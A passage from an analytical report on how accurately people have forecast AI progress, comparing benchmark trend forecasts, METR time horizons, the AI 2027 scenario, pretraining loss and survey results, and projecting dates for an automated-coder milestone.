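Kinniment and colleagues estimated almost exactly that rate in November, 3.6 months per doubling. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that rate gives 96 hours at the end of December. But Faisal describes the same update as showing that the best systems can finish tasks of about a working week, which suggests something nearer 40 hours. Forty hours would match the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and be less than half the March median.

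One explanation for the gap is that 12 hours was too high. Working back from 40 hours in November at 3.6 months per doubling gives about 6.5 hours for February, which is inside Claude Opus 4.6's interval. The change of tasks could also explain the gap, and "a working week" is a loose description with no stated success rate. The January forecast was probably too low, but it's too early to say whether the March revision was too high.

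Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks will mean much. People can, and often should, split a month-long project among several workers, which is hardly possible when debugging one failing test. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size by having some copies manage and others do the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A forecast of 100 hours would need rewriting before anyone could score it on that scale.

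### The Epoch index since 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolated from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the next year's progress. This was a demanding test. The researchers chose that date because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were just arriving, and every system that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

This backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 2024, because the researchers knew what had happened and built the scale partly from later scores. It does show that a straight-line extrapolation was not badly wrong even after a major change in how companies train AI.

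A line fitted somewhat earlier would have done worse. The breakpoint that best fits the data is April 2024. The capability of the leading systems rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. A forecast that kept the old slope would have been 0.34 units too low after one year. Under the paper's conversion, it would have understated time horizons by a factor of about 3.5.

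The researchers also tested how soon their method could detect such a change. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose the pace doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method catches every case. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only about 40% of its alarms would be real. The paper therefore recommends using the method as a prompt for investigation.

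A second speedup may have followed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which found that the company's capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace lasted a year, a forecast based on the earlier rate would fall short by a year of progress at that earlier rate. Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the shortfall would be between about four months and two years. METR's "historical rate" was already fast, because the comparison period covers almost exactly the stretch after the 2024 break.

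### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month, ending in a rapid takeoff driven by automated research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events after 16 months had reached the point the scenario assigned to between March and June 2026, a delay of two to five months, which is a small error for such an aggressive scenario.

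The average combines large errors in both directions. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave its 80% time horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter on that LessWrong thread noted that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that the scenario put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by the end of August, when the actual figure was about 75%. The 80% horizon did not pass three hours until April 2026.

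The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

By November, one of the scenario's central predictions was also ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speedup that large by November. This finding depends heavily on a single estimate from one company, and at the bottom of METR's range the five-month lead would probably disappear.

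The 70% to 90% figure is compatible with the five-month lead because it averages many predictions, while the lead concerns a single quantity. People who care about automated research have good reason to weight that quantity heavily. Naam would weight real work instead, and the scenario does badly on that measure. Its 80% time horizons are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 114 times as long as Google's.

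### Benjamin Todd's scores

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results, including forecasts Todd made in August 2025 for LEAP, a forecasting panel.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
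| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026, which Todd considers on track |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more bullish than most of the panel's, yet AI beat both a year early. Most panelists expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. Their forecast implies that the horizon would double every 5.9 months from GPT-5's 25 minutes. It actually doubled about every three months up to April, though METR revised its tasks during that period.

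By Todd's account, one mistake was often choosing a value halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. This was a reasonable hedge in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster growth would last, but growth stayed on the faster trend and then possibly exceeded it.

Todd's other mistake concerned the scale. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, whereas Todd had been treating it more like a step from 10% to 12%. The S-curve formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains why. Rearranged, it gives the odds of a correct answer:

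score / (1 − score) = *e*^(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Equal gains in capability *C* multiply the odds by the same factor. The odds roughly double when the probability rises from 2% to 4% or from 10% to 20%, but they increase by less than a quarter when it rises from 10% to 12%.

The FrontierMath forecast would have been too low even on the correct scale. In Epoch AI's tests, the best score rose from 18.7% for o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which tripled the odds. Another tripling would have brought the score to about 67% by the end of 2026. Instead, it reached 94% by September, a 23-fold increase in the odds in nine months. Growth in the odds accelerated sharply, possibly because companies trained intensively on mathematics.

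Todd's review is informal and covers only forecasts that Todd chose. Both benchmarks test fields in which a computer can check answers, so they do not represent everything AI might do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. The record therefore supports the narrower conclusion that extrapolations of capability in mathematics and programming have mostly been too low.

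### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A more dramatic change appeared in November 2026 in a metric that companies had rarely published. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

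Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, contains the same information. Loss has no pass mark and can keep falling long after ordinary benchmarks saturate, although the unpredictability of text limits how low it can go.

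In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

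Extrapolating the old trend would have produced a very large error. Loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months after the break, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

The cause is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the break reflects when OpenAI released its work more than how fast it was improving. gw considers this the best explanation so far, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

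A rough calculation suggests that the backlog could account for much of the break. Two years at 0.022 followed by nine months at 0.156 average 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the old slope instead of seven. The old slope includes the two stalled years, so the increase over OpenAI's normal rate was probably even smaller. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline in loss should slow in 2027 once it has used up the backlog, whereas the decline should stay steep if AI is speeding up the research.

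Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability measures, the Epoch index and METR's own index, the MCI, stayed on trend despite the break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas solving a hard problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning.

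Loss and capability scores can diverge widely, as an earlier pair of OpenAI models shows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the gap is 0.74 units, or 16 months of progress at the average rate. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning stage entirely.

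Someone tracking only the loss would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and may now be overestimating how much AI capabilities are speeding up. But capability scores may follow later, once companies have applied reinforcement learning to the better base models.

### How the fitting window changes a forecast

Most of the disagreements above are about how much past data to use. The table applies the three doubling times from METR's January 2026 data to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes.

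| Systems used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Projected for Claude Opus 4.6's release | Projected for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 122 hours |

After ten weeks, the projections differ by less than the uncertainty in a single measurement, so the result for Claude Opus 4.6 could not show which window was right. After 13 months, they differ by a factor of more than five. The projection from the longest window is close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, and the one from the shortest is consistent with the March forecast of over 100 hours.

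Fitting a trend to a long window of results averages out the luck of individual systems, but the trend responds slowly when the rate changes. If the true doubling time falls from seven months to four, a forecast that still uses seven will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after a year. A short window adapts faster, but the fitted slope has more random error because there are fewer points over a shorter span. If systems arrive at a steady rate, this error is proportional to the window's length to the power of −3/2, so halving the window makes it about 2.8 times as large.

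Trends measured over short windows can also mislead when one exceptional system falls near the start or end of the window. Shortly before August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research thought that an eight-hour horizon might arrive by that month. GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than it had seemed. The post gives a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, but suggests that o3 might have been a one-time jump, with slower growth since. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was more than three times GPT-5's on METR's newer suite, a doubling about every 104 days.

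## Which kind of question have forecasters answered more accurately?

In the few surveys where the same people forecast both milestones and trend metrics, they usually predicted benchmark scores more accurately than events. These surveys offer the fairest comparison, but the advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because they covered few events and some of those were harder to predict.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

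The AI Digest's survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. Every question was optional, and 317 to 380 people answered each one that asked for a number.

Most of these people already expected fast progress. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

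The table gives the median forecast for each numerical question. Forecasters could also state an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column gives the share of these intervals that contained the result.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
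| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

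On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecasts missed by 7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 10.1. A forecast of no change would have missed by an average of 39.9 points.

That comparison is too easy on the forecasters, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Using o3's scores as the starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath lowers the no-change error to about 30 points. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who ran the survey, rejected o3's SWE-bench score in *AI 2025 Forecasts* because it allowed five attempts per problem. They later learned that an older system, o1, had already scored 45% on Cybench. Correcting for both still leaves the no-change error at about 30 points, roughly three times the forecasters' average error.

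The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterward was about 10 points too high. The leaderboard described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* contains 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The combined forecast of 40% was nearly perfect because the two groups were wrong in opposite directions. Counting the FrontierMath error as 10 points raises the average error for the four benchmarks from 10.1 to 12.4.

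Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench. Some just said that the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest a model was good at cyberattacks, so for them even this benchmark question was partly about how companies would behave.

The survey's milestone questions concerned OpenAI's danger ratings for its own models.

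| Event by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rating rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy rating rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion rating rises from medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The squared errors for the three resolved questions are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average to a Brier score of 0.26. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so at first sight the same people who predicted benchmarks well did no better than chance at predicting events.

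However, three questions are too few to support that conclusion. If the events really had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, a forecaster who knew this would still expect a Brier score of 0.23. The result also depends heavily on how one question was resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected the biological and chemical question to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. The organizers later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the forecasts would have had a good Brier score of 0.14.

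The forecasters also did badly on two questions that asked for numbers. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Their forecast of public concern was more than three times the true figure, and assuming no change would have given an error of about 0.2 points instead of 1.4. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for these real-world effects than for benchmarks. If so, having a well-measured trend improved accuracy more than being asked for a number did.

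Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, had a different pattern of errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported being too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but doing fine on the risk ratings. Cotra's revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

A much smaller group answered some of the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* early that year. The group's forecasts of 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld were closer than the AI Digest medians, with errors of 11.7 and 1.8 points. But it gave the rise in the biological and chemical rating only a 25% chance. These results only weakly support the main survey's pattern, because each question had just eight to ten forecasters, who also had slightly later information.

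### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a large tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

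By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes in AI. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
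| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave the three benchmark outcomes an average probability of 12%, and experts gave them 30%. Both groups considered the olympiad result far less likely. This comparison is the most direct evidence that people predict metrics better than milestones, though it includes only one milestone.

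The benchmark forecasts were still poor. If we treat each outcome as the answer to a yes/no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.77 on the benchmarks and 0.95 on the medal, and the experts' is 0.50 and 0.84. All four are much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, which hurt their forecasts of both the test scores and the medal.

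Experts had an advantage on AI, but superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both easily beat educated members of the public, according to the institute's summary in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for AI, where quantities were changing fast.

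Forecasters in the tournament also overestimated progress on some metrics. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

Repeated questions about a metric give forecasters a chance to correct themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. Professional forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher than they expected. Steinhardt also made forecasts in the contest for 2023, and the results were close to the middle of them. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile, and the MMLU result of 86.4%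 was at the 66th. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers as a group also improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

### Milestones that came early

The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger error in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most predicted that AI would take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

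By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could do this well on the test. Anyone relying on the experts' dates would have expected this fivefold increase years too late.

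The virology milestone is a threshold on a benchmark, so it is partly a milestone question and partly a trend metric. The AI Digest gave its forecasters the current best score on each benchmark. If the virology forecasters had known how close existing systems were to the best team, they would probably have given earlier dates. Much of their error may have come from misjudging what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve.

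Forecasters have also erred in the other direction on biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomized trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI systems from mid-2025.

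| Share completing all three tasks | Superforecasters' median | Virologists' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the laboratory work best. The two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how well AI would answer virology questions and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Predicting the date of the test milestone more accurately would therefore not necessarily have helped them predict when AI would become dangerous.

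Forecasters also expected a milestone in mathematics to come later than it did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which Todd made the forecasts discussed earlier, forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Only one of these seven famous problems had been solved at the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One superforecaster, interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, said the question hadn't felt harder than others.

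Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The experts had thought this unlikely even by 2030. But Todd's review showed that they had also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a metric in the same field.

Some of the skeptical panelists thought the early dates were almost impossible because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has even stricter terms, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Its median was still December 2035 in June 2026, though only 17 people had made forecasts. As with Kurzweil's bet, these forecasts depend on the question's terms as well as on progress in AI.

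### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus analyzed a larger sample, consisting of all its resolved questions about AI. It separated yes/no questions from continuous ones, where the answer is a point on a scale. The table shows the results. Lower scores are better. The baseline for yes/no questions is the score for always saying 50%, and the baseline for continuous questions is the score for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

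| Type of question | Number | Community's score | Baseline score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Continuous (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.172 | 44% |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. Metaculus first rescales each question so that the possible answers run from 0 to 1. If *F*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that the answer will be at most *x*, then

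CRPS = ∫₀¹ (*F*(*x*) − *I*(*x*))² d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the true answer is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula treats each possible *x* as a separate yes/no question and averages the Brier scores.

The analysis compares answer formats, not milestones with metrics. The Metaculus community seemed to do much better on continuous questions than on yes/no questions, but the continuous group includes milestone questions such as "When will the first general AI system be devised?" because their answers are dates. The yes/no group also covers much more than AI's abilities, including new laws and company strategies.

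The 44% improvement also depends on the range of answers the question's author allowed. Suppose everyone knows that a score will be between 40 and 60, a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over that range, and the result is 50. If the question allows answers from 0 to 100, the forecaster's CRPS is 0.017 and the baseline is 0.083, an improvement of 80%. If it allows only answers from 40 to 60, the same forecast matches the baseline and shows no improvement.

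The numerical forecasts look less impressive under a logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability density the forecaster placed on the true answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used this score on 69 questions about AI progress. Metaculus's forecasts beat the uniform baseline about 70% of the time, but their average score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's continuous questions (higher is better). The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than CRPS does, and Metaculus found overconfidence in its worst continuous forecasts about AI.

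An earlier Metaculus tournament asked a group of experienced forecasters and AI safety experts both types of question. Prieto reports average logarithmic scores of 1.766 on 11 continuous questions and 0.246 on 23 yes/no questions. These averages don't show which type the group answered better, because the two types are scored on different scales. The score for a yes/no question has an upper limit because no probability can exceed 100%, whereas a narrow enough distribution over numbers can earn an arbitrarily high score.

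AI questions have been unusually hard for Metaculus forecasters, both in yes/no and continuous formats. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports a community Brier score of 0.210 on yes/no questions about AI, compared with 0.127 on yes/no questions in general. Prieto's comparison shows a similar gap for continuous questions. Whether a question is about AI may therefore affect accuracy more than whether its answer is a number or an event.

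### Why the two records are hard to compare

The choice of threshold can make the same belief look excellent or terrible. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of about 60%, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. The actual score is 75%, so the central estimate is 15 points too low. Now suppose that someone uses the forecaster's distribution to answer a milestone question about the same benchmark:

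| Milestone | Probability implied by the distribution | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score reaches 50% | 84% | Yes | 0.03 |
| The score reaches 60% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| The score reaches 75% | 7% | Yes | 0.87 |

People who write milestone questions usually choose impressive achievements, which forecasters tend to consider unlikely. If forecasters systematically underestimate progress, their errors will be largest on these questions. An olympiad gold medal was such an achievement in 2022. This could explain why forecasters gave it a lower probability than the benchmark results, even if people are equally good at both kinds of forecasting.

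The errors are also hard to compare because they are in different units. The virology forecasts were at least five years late, while the Cybench forecast was 20 points low. Converting points to years depends on how fast scores rise. Being 20 points low corresponds to being six months late if a benchmark rises by 40 points a year, but five years late if it rises by 4. An error in years will therefore look worst where forecasters expected progress to be slow.

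Another complication is that OpenAI's risk ratings partly reflect the company's conduct. Benchmark forecasts have less of this problem because outside researchers can often run the test themselves.

A fair experiment would ask one group for a probability distribution for a score on a given date, and another group how likely the score is to reach each of several thresholds by that date. The same scoring rule could then apply to both groups. None of the studies above did this. They support only the claim that forecasters do relatively well when they predict a familiar benchmark about a year ahead and know its current score.

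### Is underestimation the bigger problem?

In forecasts of AI capabilities, the shared tendency to expect slow progress has probably caused more error than the choice of question. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on all three benchmarks and the medal, and LEAP's experts did the same on both FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize. People who expected progress to be several times slower than it was would have been wrong on either kind of question.

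This tendency has exceptions. The median AI Digest forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly right on RE-Bench. These forecasters expected faster progress than most people did, which may explain why their errors were more balanced. The bias also depends on what forecasters are predicting. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors canceled out, leaving no sign of bias.

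Moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount would therefore be a mistake. The evidence supports expecting higher benchmark scores than the typical forecaster does, but, as the laboratory trial shows, it doesn't support the same correction for practical effects. Revenue is an exception, since even the AI Digest's optimistic respondents predicted only half the actual figure.

Still, the form of a question can affect the answer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP panelists predicted both the value of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026.

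| Group | Median horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight-hour date if that growth continued | Median date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The third column assumes that the horizon keeps growing at the rate each group expected for the rest of 2026. For the experts, this is a doubling about every seven months. Their date of 2030 would require growth to slow in 2027 to a doubling every two and a half to three years. Some panelists may have expected such a slowdown, and the medians for the two questions could come from different people. But a gap of nine years or more in the public's answers is hard to explain that way. Many people probably gave the date without working out what their forecast of the horizon implied. The superforecasters' two answers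 differ by only a few months, perhaps because they have more practice at checking whether their forecasts are consistent.

The forecasts of the horizon itself were also too low, though by less. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon had already grown almost nine-tenths as much as the experts had expected it to grow by the end of December.

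Accuracy on metrics hasn't shown whose dates for distant milestones are more reliable. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The AI Futures Project remarks that the respondents' success on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that their median date of 2030 is on track. But forecasters with later dates did just as well on the benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was also nearly uncorrelated with estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100.

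## How can a trend be turned into a date for a dangerous capability?

To convert a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a metric, a growth rate and the value of the metric at which the capability counts as achieved. The AI Futures Project has made these choices for its Automated Coder milestone and revised them several times in 2026. Its published forecasts show how far each choice can move the date.

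### The AI Futures Model

The group uses a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which follows AI development through three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose good research directions, and finally improves itself much faster than people could improve it. The milestones mark points along this path, and one of the last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

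The model measures capability in effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the calculation, effective compute doubles. Each milestone corresponds to some level of effective compute, but nobody can observe the level an Automated Coder needs, so it is inferred from a trend that can be extrapolated. The model first used METR's time horizon for this, and coding uplift and company revenue were added in August 2026.

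### Dates from the time horizon

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was a cut in the required 80% horizon from three years to one. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

To separate the two changes, the table starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and assumes steady exponential growth from then. A working year is about 2,000 hours, based on METR's assumption of 167 hours in a working month.

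| Doubling time | Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Three years | 12.3 | September 2031 |
| 5.5 months | One year | 10.7 | End of 2030 |
| 4 months | Three years | 12.3 | March 2030 |
| 4 months | One year | 10.7 | August 2029 |

Together, the changes bring the date forward by 25 months. The faster doubling time accounts for 16 to 18 of those months, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest.

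The required horizon is still harder to estimate than the doubling time. METR can improve the estimate of the doubling time by testing more systems, but no test shows the horizon at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive. That is a reasonable response to a surprising system, but no measurement shows whether one year is a better figure than ten. Requiring ten years instead of one would add 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

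Kokotajlo's medians are one to two years earlier than the dates in the table, mainly because the model allows growth to speed up. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months

With *d* = 4 and *r* = 0.9, the horizon reaches one year after 27 months, in May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median. It reaches three years only two months later and becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029. The milestone therefore has a date even if, as the authors suspect, no finite horizon is long enough.

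If growth accelerates, the result depends less on the requirement, but it also depends on *r*. Raising *r* to 0.95 delays the one-year horizon by about seven months, and steady growth delays it by nearly sixteen months. Lifland and colleagues report that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will accelerate.

### Dates from uplift

The authors now prefer coding uplift because they think they can estimate the value needed for an Automated Coder much more precisely. Their simplest uplift model works with uplift minus one, the extra output that AI provides. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one starts at zero. If it doubles every *d* months from a present uplift of *u*₀, it will reach the required uplift *u** after

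*d* × log₂((*u** − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, or about 21 months at 5 months each. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
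|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 32 | 4.95 | February 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.89 | April 2030 |

The requirement of 32, the full model's median, was lowered to 20 because the model doesn't account for how companies can use AI for coding less efficiently than they would use people. That choice changes the date by less than four months, which supports the claim that the uplift model depends less on a guess about the milestone.

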